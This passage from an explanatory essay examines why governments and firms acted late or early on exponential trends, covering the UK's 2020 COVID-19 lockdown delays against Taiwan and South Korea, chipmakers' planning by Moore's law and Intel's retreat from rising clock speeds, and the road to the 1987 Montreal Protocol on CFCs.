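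Misplaced confidence did more damage in February. The Inquiry blames "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread view that the UK was well prepared for a pandemic. In October 2019 an international index had ranked the UK second in the world for readiness, behind the United States. Ministers who believed this had little reason to check how many tests the country could run in a day, or to prepare for tracing to fail.

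None of the four governments had a plan for a lockdown either. They had not worked out how to impose one, how it would affect schools and businesses, or how to end it. The Inquiry found that a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time they first considered one. Governments without a plan take longer to respond, and with infections doubling every three days, each extra week of preparation meant five times as many infections.

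Another explanation is that ministers and officials could not grasp exponential growth. Whitty told the Inquiry in November 2023 that people in government had struggled to see how quickly it turns small numbers into large ones, which surprised him because so many of them had studied economics. Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, was "bamboozled" and that watching him try to understand the statistics was "awful", according to Novara Media's *No 10’s Toxic Covid Culture Didn’t Just Vanish With the Tories*. But Vallance wrote those entries after the first lockdown began, so they are poor evidence about the decision in March.

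Whitty's testimony deserves more weight because he was there. But in mid-March the government was relying on a written projection for London, not on anyone's intuition. The date in that projection was wrong because scientists had supplied the wrong doubling time. Even a prime minister who understood exponential growth perfectly would have drawn the same conclusion from it. Poor intuition could have mattered more in February, when Britain had a few dozen known cases and no official projection that hospitals would fill within weeks.

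Autumn 2020 helps separate these explanations because several no longer applied. Scientists understood the virus, testing had expanded greatly, nobody still believed that Britain was well prepared, and the government had already run a lockdown. On 21 September, SAGE recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The government instead relied on a six-person limit on gatherings and regional tiers of restrictions in England. Knock and colleagues estimate that these measures slowed the spread in most regions but did not stop the growth. A second national lockdown began on 5 November.

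The Inquiry called this repetition "inexcusable". It found that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, or possibly prevented it. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and had no nationwide lockdown that autumn. In December, as a more transmissible variant spread from Kent, all four governments kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas and reversed them only when infections had reached critical levels.

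Even with better data and experience, the UK government was still reluctant, as it had been in March, to impose restrictions that would certainly do a lot of damage to prevent harm that was some weeks away. According to the Inquiry, Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions in the autumn, and by the time he settled on them the epidemic was out of control. The wrong growth estimate was the most important cause of the delay in mid-March, but this reluctance better explains the year as a whole.

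### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases to the World Health Organization. It opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January and confirmed its first case the next day. Within a week it had banned the export of surgical masks and linked its health insurance and immigration records so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently travelled to China. On 2 February, with about ten confirmed cases, it postponed the new school term by two weeks.

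*Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19* (Nguyen, Phan et al., 2021) compared the timing of restrictions in 14 countries and territories. Taiwan began isolating every confirmed or suspected patient in a medical facility on 21 January, 11 days before its tenth case. Singapore did so eight days before its tenth case, and Hong Kong four days before. None of the European or North American countries in the study adopted such a policy.

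South Korea, by contrast, acted when it had only four confirmed cases. On 27 January, health officials called representatives of medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop a test as fast as they could. The government approved the first test a week later. On 18 February it found a case connected to a large church congregation in Daegu, and over the next two weeks the national total rose from 31 to more than 5,000.

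Confirmed cases in South Korea were doubling about every two days, faster than anywhere in Europe, although part of the rise came from testing that detected earlier infections. South Korea brought the outbreak under control by testing on a huge scale, tracing contacts and isolating the people it found. It also closed public venues and schools but, according to Nguyen and colleagues, did not close its cities or borders during this period.

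By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea about 900. England passed 66,000 deaths at the start of December.

Taiwan and South Korea had both recently suffered outbreaks of related viruses. SARS, which was deadlier than the new virus, killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003 and led the authorities to seal off a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. Taiwan set up its command centre the following year. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. Tests were scarce, and the government at first refused to name the affected hospitals. Afterwards parliament changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and tracers could use phone and payment records. Those reforms made the meeting at the railway station possible.

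Memory of earlier outbreaks does not by itself explain why some governments acted early. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, most of them around Toronto, yet Canada introduced its main restrictions in mid-March 2020, at about the same time as other Western countries. Taiwan and South Korea had used their experience to create standing organisations and legal powers, and their officials knew what they were supposed to do. Britain's plans were largely for influenza and assumed that a new virus would spread through the population whatever the government did.

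Geography certainly helped Taiwan and South Korea control who came in, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is also an island and made little use of it. Taiwan also had close business ties with mainland China and heavy air traffic. Vietnam, which shares a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with China, also acted in January and recorded 35 deaths in 2020. South Korea's handling of the Daegu outbreak is also hard to explain by geography, since the virus was by then spreading rapidly inside the country.

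Other objections are stronger. Many people in both places already wore masks when ill, and they accepted a level of surveillance that Europeans might have resisted more. It's also hard to tell which measure worked. Nguyen and colleagues credit isolating all confirmed cases. In Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, new cases were 8% to 11% of active cases before any closures, compared with 16% to 26% in seven European and North American countries before they took any measures. But the places that isolated every patient also tested and traced more and screened travellers, so the comparison can't show the effect of any single policy.

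Neither Taiwan nor South Korea was responding to an exponential trend when it first acted. On 21 January, Taiwan had no local curve to extrapolate. It was reacting to an unexplained respiratory disease in China, a type of event it had decided years earlier to treat as an emergency. Acting this early made the doubling time much less important. A country that acts at 10 cases instead of 1,000 gains between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days if cases double every three days, so it can misjudge the growth rate and still have time to respond. Widespread testing also shortened the detection lag, so South Korea could see within days whether its measures were working.

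Early steps such as checking passengers, buying tests and delaying a school term would also have cost little if the virus had died out, as SARS did in 2003. Britain waited until the only effective measures were extremely expensive, which was a reason to hesitate further.

### Copying the neighbours

Most governments followed neither Taiwan's example nor their own case counts. Arnold and colleagues list the order in which European countries locked down: Italy on 9 March, Ireland on the 12th, Albania and Poland on the 13th, Spain on the 14th, Serbia on the 15th, then Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania on the 16th. Their epidemics were at very different stages. School closures show the same pattern in the data of Nguyen and colleagues:

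| Country | First school closures | Days since tenth confirmed case |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 11 March | 15 |
| United States | 12 March | 39 |
| Canada | 14 March | 20 |
| France | 16 March | 38 |
| Germany | 16 March | 44 |
| United Kingdom | 18 March | 24 |

Six governments acted within eight days of one another, although some were nearly three times as far past their tenth case, in days, as others. The tenth case is a crude marker because several of these countries had small early clusters that did not lead directly to the main outbreak. Still, six separate epidemics are unlikely to have all crossed the same threshold in the same week.

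In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) statistically analysed when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as closing schools and banning public events. The number of other countries that had already adopted a measure, particularly in the same region, predicted a government's decision better than its own country's circumstances did. Countries with stronger democratic institutions were slower to act but more influenced by what other countries did.

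Ferguson similarly told The Times in December 2020 that British scientists had watched China lock down and assumed that no European government could get away with it. When Italy locked down, they realised that Britain could too. Estimates of the doubling time could not have changed their view of what was politically possible in this way.

Copying another government can be reasonable. When reported cases are 12 days old, a neighbour two weeks further into the same epidemic is one of the best available sources of information, and Pellis and colleagues used that comparison to correct SAGE's estimate. Sebhatu and colleagues cannot fully distinguish governments that learned from Italy's hospitals from those that only wanted political cover. In either case, governments tended to wait until another had acted, and the first European country to act did so only after 366 deaths.

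A country that copies other countries' lockdowns can also end up acting while its own case count is low. South Africa locked down on 27 March with 927 known cases, and India on 24 March with about half as many, in the same week as Britain. Pellis and colleagues thought at the time that acting this early might greatly improve both countries' chances of containing the virus. The lockdowns gave them time, but India's stranded millions of migrant workers without an income, and both countries later had very large epidemics.

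## Why did chipmakers plan by Moore's law, and where did it mislead them?

Chipmakers planned by Moore's law because a company that fell behind its competitors lost money, and because a shared timetable let many suppliers prepare for the same new generation of chips. The law's forecast that the number of components on a chip would double regularly held up well for about fifty years. It misled companies most when they assumed that clock speed, the rate at which a processor works through its steps, would keep rising too. By 1999 engineers at Intel, the leading maker of processors, had calculated that chips would soon run impossibly hot if clock speeds kept rising, but the company kept planning for much faster clocks until 2004.

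### A forecast from a handful of chips

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, were still so expensive that the military was the main buyer. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that he mainly wanted to tell readers the circuits would become cheap.

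Moore's argument started from cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads out the cost of making and packaging it, but also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. So at any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* reports that Moore's curves put that number at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965.

Moore then plotted the number of components on actual chips. His first point was a single transistor from 1959 and his last was a chip with about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released, with a few of the company's other circuits in between. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five points in an earlier internal version. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, so Moore extended the trend for another decade, from about 60 components to about 60,000. He thought manufacturers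 could reach that number with their existing methods.

Moore did not expect to be very accurate, and experts' forecasts were little help to him. At a conference in 1964, a Westinghouse executive predicted 250,000 logic gates (simple circuits made of a few components) on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Moore's team was struggling to make a handful, and he found the idea ridiculous, but it came true. The forecast he had considered most perceptive, 750 million gates a year for the whole industry, was far too low.

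In 1975 Moore checked his forecast and worked out where the growth had come from. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, writes his breakdown as

components per chip = k · (chip area / area per component)

Since 1959 chips had become 20 times larger and components 32 times denser. Together these changes account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip, but Moore put the total increase at about 64,000-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "cleverness", meaning better designs that wasted less space. Designers had almost run out of space to save, and he thought they could gain at most another factor of four. Nearly half of the doublings had come from these savings, so without them the doubling time would rise from one year to about two.

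This method was better than extending a line because Moore considered what had produced the growth and whether each cause would last. He still got the timing wrong. He expected a new kind of memory chip to keep the yearly doubling going for another five years, but stray radiation from the packaging erased its data. Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, gave up on the product, and the slower growth began immediately. Tuomi also objects that the 1975 calculation relied on a 64,000-component chip that did not exist.

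The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, came from memory chips rather than from Moore. Their capacity typically quadrupled every three years, which is the same rate, and journalists and engineers gradually attached that rate to Moore's name.

### How the forecast became a schedule

Flamm, an economist, thinks chipmakers kept to Moore's law because each believed its competitors would bring out new chips on roughly that schedule, not because the pace was inevitable. Each might have earned more at a slower pace if the others had slowed down too, but none could risk slowing down alone.

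Moore called falling a generation behind in manufacturing equipment "competitively catastrophic". He compared the chip business to selling land, at a price that had stayed around a billion dollars an acre of silicon for decades. A new generation of equipment typically made features 30% smaller in each direction, which cut the area of a component to about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A company one generation behind therefore needed about twice as much silicon for the same circuit, and its chips were also slower.

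A chipmaker also can't move to a new generation alone. It needs lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon, along with masks that hold the pattern, coatings that react to the light and instruments that can inspect the finer lines. Its designers need software that can handle more transistors. If any of these is late, the rest sit idle in an expensive factory. The cost of a factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion by 2015, according to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. Suppliers have to start work years before the first sale, which is less risky if they know when everyone else will be ready.

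Moore says that companies noticed the pattern only gradually and then tried to continue it. American firms began to coordinate formally after Japanese competitors overtook them in the mid-1980s. In 1987 they formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, and the US Defense Department agreed to pay half of its $200 million annual budget. Participants in SEMATECH's early workshops found that lithography tools took so long to develop that companies would have to choose them quickly to meet their goals for 1993.

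In 1991 a government advisory committee asked whether the United States could reach the chip generation it expected after 2000 a few years early. Spencer and Seidel report in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the industry generally thought this was technically possible but was unsure that it would pay. The chipmakers' trade association took over the work and asked Moore to lead it. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to agree on a 15-year plan.

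The plan gave a date for each generation of chips and listed its requirements. The 1998 targets were features of 0.25 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), memory chips holding 256 megabits, and a processing cost of $3.80 per square centimetre of silicon. The planners allotted 35% of that cost, about $1.33, to lithography. An equipment maker could see in 1993 what its machines would have to do five years later and roughly how much its customers could afford.

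The plan also affected decisions outside lithography. It concluded that the industry was spending too little on design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH's board started new programmes in those areas in 1993. The US government used the plan to set research priorities. The plan cost about $1 million a year, far less than building one factory for the wrong generation of chips.

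When the planners met again in 1994, many experts doubted that the industry could keep up the pace for another 15 years. But the participants could not agree on a slower rate, so they assumed the old one. A familiar trend is useful for planning because everybody already knows the next date. For the same reason, it can remain the official assumption after many of the people using it have begun to doubt it.

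In practice the industry went faster than the plan. Kyu's dates for new generations of processors show how far ahead it got:

| Smallest feature, in microns | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Processors with features of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 | 2010 | January 2006 |

The roadmap's dates are for memory chips, so the comparison is rough. According to Moore, once companies knew a new generation would arrive every three years, they tried to get ahead by moving every two years. The 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year interval for its next step. The 1999 edition called for a return to three years, but the industry ignored it. Flamm adds that Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were putting pressure on everyone at the time, and thinks it may be impossible to say how much of the acceleration came from the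 roadmap.

In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its tables used colours to show which targets were in doubt. White meant manufacturers already had a solution, and yellow meant somebody knew of one. Red meant nobody knew of one, and engineers called the red area the "red brick wall".

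The 2001 edition, for example, marked in red its target of shrinking the cell that stores one bit of memory from 0.135 square microns to 0.0041 by 2013. This gave researchers 12 years to find a new approach. By 2007 they had one, a radically different transistor structure, and manufacturers got past the wall by 2013. Later editions moved the 2013 target up and down several times, but the last figure was only about 15% larger than the 2001 figure.

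Kyu, who studied the published editions, concludes that the roadmaps were guides rather than company plans. They set deadlines for solving particular problems, but they did not specify the solutions, provide research funding or cover what customers would buy. Fewer and fewer companies could afford to follow them. The last international edition, dated 2015, came out in 2016, and a successor with a broader agenda replaced it.

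### Did the law drive the industry?

The Computer History Museum describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that comes true partly because people plan by it. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, notes that other scholars have argued the same. The historian Christophe Lécuyer calls the law a management tool that Moore's companies kept revising. Tuomi denies that it ever accurately described the industry or drove its progress.

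Tuomi found that growth was irregular. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, about every 33 months after the 386 chip of the mid-1980s, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. He argues that people preserved the law by changing its definition and choosing chips that fitted it. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as one version of the law holds, Intel's processors would have gone from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to more than a billion in 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

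But Moore's two-year doubling fits the same figures well. It predicts about 52 million transistors for 2000, roughly a quarter too many after 29 years. Part of that accuracy came late, when Intel began putting large amounts of tightly packed memory on its processors. So Tuomi is right that the curve was much less smooth than the usual charts suggest. It was a good guide over decades, but a company relying on it for a single product could have gone badly wrong.

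Tuomi has a stronger case about what drove the industry before the 1980s. Moore later doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Between 1965 and 1968, companies couldn't design useful products as complex as Moore's curve allowed. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem because they were simple to design and sold in large numbers. Tuomi thinks the industry's unusual economics explain its growth better than any forecast does, because supply usually ran ahead of demand and companies made whatever the technology allowed.

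By the 1990s the forecast almost certainly had some influence, because hundreds of engineers were meeting to turn it into dates and budgets. How much influence it had is still unclear, for the reason Flamm gives. Agreeing on a date can speed up investment only if there is a physical way to make the chip work. The industry's plans for clock speed failed even though they were equally firm.

### Why smaller transistors stopped running cooler

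For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard explained why in 1974. When a transistor switches on and off, it uses power in proportion to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If engineers make every dimension 30% smaller and cut the voltage by 30%, the capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as fast. The power it uses becomes

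0.7 · 0.7² · (1/0.7) = 0.49

The transistor also takes up 49% of its old area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. Each uses half the power, so the chip gets no hotter even though it runs 43% faster, a relationship known as Dennard scaling.

Chipmakers have to cut the voltage to shrink transistors without raising the heat per square centimetre. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so that heat doubles with every generation.

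Engineers could not cut it indefinitely because of leakage. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and that threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage if the transistor is to stay fast. Even below the threshold, a little current gets through. In Borkar (1999), *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, a hot chip leaks ten times as much for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold. Lowering it by 15% from 450 millivolts, or by about 68 millivolts, multiplies the leakage by

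10^(68/100) ≈ 4.8

Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, assumed that leakage current would increase fivefold per generation. With more transistors on each chip but a lower voltage, he expected the total power lost to leakage to grow about fivefold as well, while the power doing useful work stayed constant. Leakage equal to 1% of the useful power would then grow to 5%, 25% and 125% over the next three generations, so designers could treat it as negligible for most of that time.

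Better manufacturing could not remove this limit. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that the relation between threshold voltage and leakage depends on a voltage that is set by temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. Dennard had pointed this out in his original paper. By the 0.13-micron generation, around 2001, supply voltages had almost stopped falling.

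Chips had been getting hotter well before then, because designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. Shrinking the transistors alone would have raised speeds by 43% per generation, but Intel roughly doubled them each generation, partly by splitting the work into shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s.

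### Intel's warnings about heat

Borkar published his warning in 1999, when chips with 0.6-micron features, already several years old, gave off more heat per square centimetre than the coil of a kitchen hot plate. If existing trends continued, a leading processor's power use would rise from 100 watts to about 2,000 watts in 2010, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If voltages stopped falling, it could reach 10,000 watts.

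He thought designers could manage about 200 watts by limiting the size of the chip. If 200 watts is the danger level X, the formula for the time left gives one doubling, or two and a half years from 1999. A new processor takes several years to design. If the response lag is four years, designers should have changed course when chips reached

200 · 2^(−4/2.5) ≈ 66 watts

By Borkar's own figures, that point had already passed.

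On 5 February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's head of chip architecture, gave the same warning at a major engineering conference in San Francisco. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) says that power would soon be a limiting factor and that "business as usual" would not work. In person, he said that by 2010 chips would produce heat more densely than a nuclear reactor, according to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports that he expected them to match the surface of the sun by 2015.

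As a remedy, Gelsinger proposed putting several processors, now usually called cores, on one chip. He cited his colleague Fred Pollack's rule of thumb that a new processor design with twice the area is only about 1.4 times as fast. Two separate processors in that doubled area can do nearly twice the work of one, if the work divides into independent parts. IBM was already taking this approach with its POWER4 chip.

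Yet the same paper ends by predicting that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). Clock speeds had been doubling about every two years, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz, so the speed forecast roughly continued the old trend. Gelsinger evidently did not apply his warning about power to his forecast of speed.

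Experience had taught Intel to distrust caution about clock speeds. In 1989 Gelsinger and colleagues had forecast the processor of 2000, and they got the number of transistors nearly right but the speed far too low. The forecast for 2010 went wrong in the other direction:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in 2000 | 50 million | 42 million |
| Clock speed in 2000 | over 0.25 gigahertz | 1.5 gigahertz |
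| Transistors in 2010 | 1 billion | just over 1 billion |
| Clock speed in 2010 | 20 to 30 gigahertz | just over 3 gigahertz |

Earlier experience also gave chipmakers reason to expect progress to continue. Khan describes a long history, starting in the 1960s, of experts announcing limits to chipmaking that failed to arrive. The industry had also solved a power crisis before. In the 1980s, chips that used more than 10 watts were causing trouble, so manufacturers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that cut a processor's power to about a tenth. In 2001 they had no comparable replacement ready, but an engineer who remembered the earlier crisis could reasonably hope for one.

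### From faster clocks to more cores

For the next three years Intel worked on the heat problem while planning products that would make it worse. In November 2001 Intel, still trying to keep the trend going, announced a new transistor design. The company's director of components research acknowledged "fundamental problems" with power, heat and leakage, and said the goal was chips that ran ten times as fast.

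By September 2003 Intel was preparing to launch Prescott, a new version of the Pentium 4 that reportedly used 103 watts, some 20 watts more than the existing version. Gelsinger, by then chief technology officer, told journalists that "100W for a desktop is OK" (The Register, *Gelsinger*, 2003). That was far below Borkar's curve, which passes 300 watts at about that time. Some of the difference is because desktop chips tend to use less power than the most powerful chips, but designers had probably also begun to limit power.

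In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Prescott processor, and brought forward its dual-core chips. That October it dropped a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Intel said it cancelled Tejas to get dual-core chips to customers sooner, but heat is the most plausible reason it needed them sooner. Horowitz and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel, wrote in 2005 that power had become "the number one problem in modern chip design" and that the rapid rise in clock speeds had recently stopped.

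Several slower cores can do the same work as one fast core with less power, because a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Suppose that halving the clock speed lets engineers cut the voltage by 20%. Two such cores together use

2 · 0.8² · 0.5 = 0.64

of the power of the original and, on work that divides evenly, finish just as much. But many programs do not divide evenly. Until then an old program had run faster on each new processor without any changes, and now programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit from the extra cores. So the change moved part of the cost from chipmakers to everybody who wrote software.

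The number of transistors kept doubling about every two years for another decade. Manufacturers could still shrink transistors after they could no longer make them run proportionally cooler, and they used the extra ones for more cores and memory. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for thirty years because both depended on shrinking, and the forecasts treated them as parts of one trend. But clock speed also depended on falling voltages, so it stopped rising when voltages stopped falling. Anyone who had broken down the growth in speed into its causes, as Moore did for the growth in components in 1975, could have seen that one of them was running out, and Borkar did so five years before Intel changed course.

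Intel acted on the warning, but late. Waiting was defensible in 2001, when its researchers were still testing ways to reduce leakage and the company could hope to learn from the results. By 2003 Intel was close to the limit and the successor to its current processor would run even hotter. It lost a processor design because of the delay.

Chipmakers kept raising transistor counts because it was profitable. Faster clocks had also been profitable for years, since buyers compared computers by their speed in gigahertz. Intel gave up the race for clock speed once heat threatened its own products. Customers would not buy a computer they couldn't keep cool, so Intel stood to lose sales from the problem it had caused. No government had to force either decision, because both were in the company's financial interest.

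## Why did governments restrict ozone-depleting chemicals before the harm was proved?

In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, before anyone had proved that these gases had damaged the ozone layer. By then scientists agreed on the basic chemistry, the United States wanted a treaty, and American manufacturers had dropped their opposition. The first limits were also modest and easy to tighten later. But the governments were acting later than they realised, because a hole had been opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring since about 1980, and the models behind the negotiations could not reproduce it.

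### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and eye disease.

Chemists developed the first CFC in 1928 to replace the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs don't burn, are not toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gas ended up:

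1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs and rain does not wash them out, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O3 → ClO + O2.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O2.

The last step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react again. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a less reactive compound, so even a trace of chlorine matters.

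Two other scientists had described the chlorine reactions a year earlier while studying rocket exhaust. According to Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), scientists then thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine. Molina and Rowland had found a large and growing source of it. They shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1995, but in 1974 it was an untested prediction.

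### How fast emissions grew

The most useful figures from the time are in UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), which the United Nations Environment Programme prepared for the treaty negotiators. They show world emissions of the two most common CFCs, in millions of kilograms a year:

| Year | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 38 | 89 |
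| 1970 | 191 | 301 |
| 1975 | 324 | 435 |
| 1980 | 265 | 382 |
| 1985 | 298 | 431 |

CFC-11 emissions grew fivefold in the 1960s, which gives a doubling time of

10 / log2(191/38) ≈ 4.3 years

If they had kept doubling at that pace, they would have passed 2 billion kg a year by 1985, about seven times the actual figure. Instead, their growth slowed in the early 1970s, and they fell after 1975. They grew again in the early 1980s, but only by about 2.4% a year, or one doubling every 29 years. Emissions of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, grew throughout and roughly tripled between 1975 and 1985.

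The fall in emissions after 1975 did not reduce the amount of CFCs in the air, because they last so long. The amount in the atmosphere, B, changes each year by

E − B/τ

where E is the year's emissions and τ is the average lifetime of the gas. UNEP put the lifetime at 65 years for CFC-11 and 130 years for CFC-12. If emissions stay constant, B keeps rising until it reaches E · τ. For CFC-11 at the 1985 rate, this is 298 × 65, or about 19 billion kg. All the CFC-11 that anyone had released by 1985 came to only about 5.5 billion kg, so freezing emissions would eventually have more than tripled the amount in the air. To stop the increase immediately, the world would have had to cut emissions to 85 million kg a year or less (5.5 billion divided by 65), a reduction of over 70%.

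### From spray cans to a treaty

At a press conference, Molina and Rowland warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone, and they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a fierce response from industry. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB.

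Consumers began to boycott spray cans anyway. SC Johnson, a maker of household products, broke with the rest of the industry and advertised its sprays as free of CFCs, and others followed. The alternatives, such as hydrocarbon gases and simple pumps, were usually cheaper. By the time American regulators banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, nearly every American company had given them up. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe did not.

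In 1977 Congress made further regulation easier by authorising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger public health. The agency did not have to prove that harm had occurred.

The issue then faded for several years. The ban had ended the use of CFCs that people saw every day, emissions had fallen, and the predicted ozone loss shrank as chemists refined their models. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of more than 15%, but by 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%, so waiting looked more reasonable than before.

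International talks made little progress. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, which several of them had already done. The European Community preferred its own cap on production capacity, which left its factories room to expand. Each side proposed a rule that would require almost no change at home. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. It set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex.

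Formal negotiations on limits opened in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to freeze their use of three halons, related gases that contain bromine and are used to put out fires.

### The 1987 model comparison

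Early in 1987 the United States gave other countries' delegations an EPA analysis of how much ozone various limits would save. The analysis came from a single simplified model, and the other delegations could not check it. UNEP therefore brought seven scientists from Belgium, Norway, Britain and the United States to Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. They compared the results of five models that used the same assumptions about emissions.

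Without controls, the use of these chemicals would grow by an average of 2.5% a year, reaching five times its 1985 level by 2050. The scientists calculated that if most rich countries froze CFC-11 and CFC-12 but did not limit the other chemicals, the world would lose between 6.1% and 10.2% of its ozone by 2050, depending on the model. If every country froze all the main chemicals at 1990 levels, the loss would be less than 2%.

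The partial freeze did so little because of the exceptions. The scenarios assumed that a fifth of use in rich countries would escape the rules and that use in developing countries would keep growing. Both parts started small and grew exponentially, so after 65 years they dominated the total. Even large cuts by the countries that complied would have left emissions far above the 1985 level of 298 million kg:

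| Policy for CFC-11 in rich countries | Compliance in rich countries | World emissions in 2050, in millions of kg |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 80% | 990 |
| 25% cut | 80% | 901 |
| 50% cut | 80% | 844 |
| 50% cut | 100% | 657 |

In the table, going from a freeze to a 50% cut lowers emissions in 2050 by only 15%, while getting the remaining rich countries to comply lowers them by another 22%. These figures gave negotiators reason to worry at least as much about which countries signed as about how deeply they cut. The final treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. It gave developing countries ten extra years, but only if they kept their use below 0.3 kg per person, down from 0.5 kg in the scenarios.

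The scientists called the choice of scenario "the largest single uncertainty" in their results. It mattered more than the differences between the models, which agreed to within a factor of two. The scenario they were given included an EPA estimate of the share of CFCs that developing countries already used. They considered this estimate questionable, and the share had a huge effect on the results. Haas (1992) reports in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that projected harm to public health was also sensitive to the assumed growth in emissions, and was 90% greater with growth of 2.5% a year than with 1.2%.

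The models' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they all treated the chemistry in much the same way and would all be wrong if that chemistry was incomplete. The scientists acknowledged this, adding that "no model has yet been adequately validated against the real atmosphere", and recommended that the treaty allow a quick response to surprises. Still, European and American models produced similar results for the same question, so delegations could stop disputing the EPA's model and argue about the limits.

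### What the Europeans objected to

The strongest opposition to restrictions came from the European Community, supported by Japan and the Soviet Union. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says the Community relied heavily on data and arguments from a few chemical companies, mainly ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Company executives sat on official delegations, and his team once came across an official European instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead. He was their opponent, so his account of their motives needs some caution.

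The companies argued that the science was unproven and that substitutes did not exist or cost too much. They had a case on the first point. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed, if anything, a decrease. Models predicted no global loss of ozone for at least another 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels.

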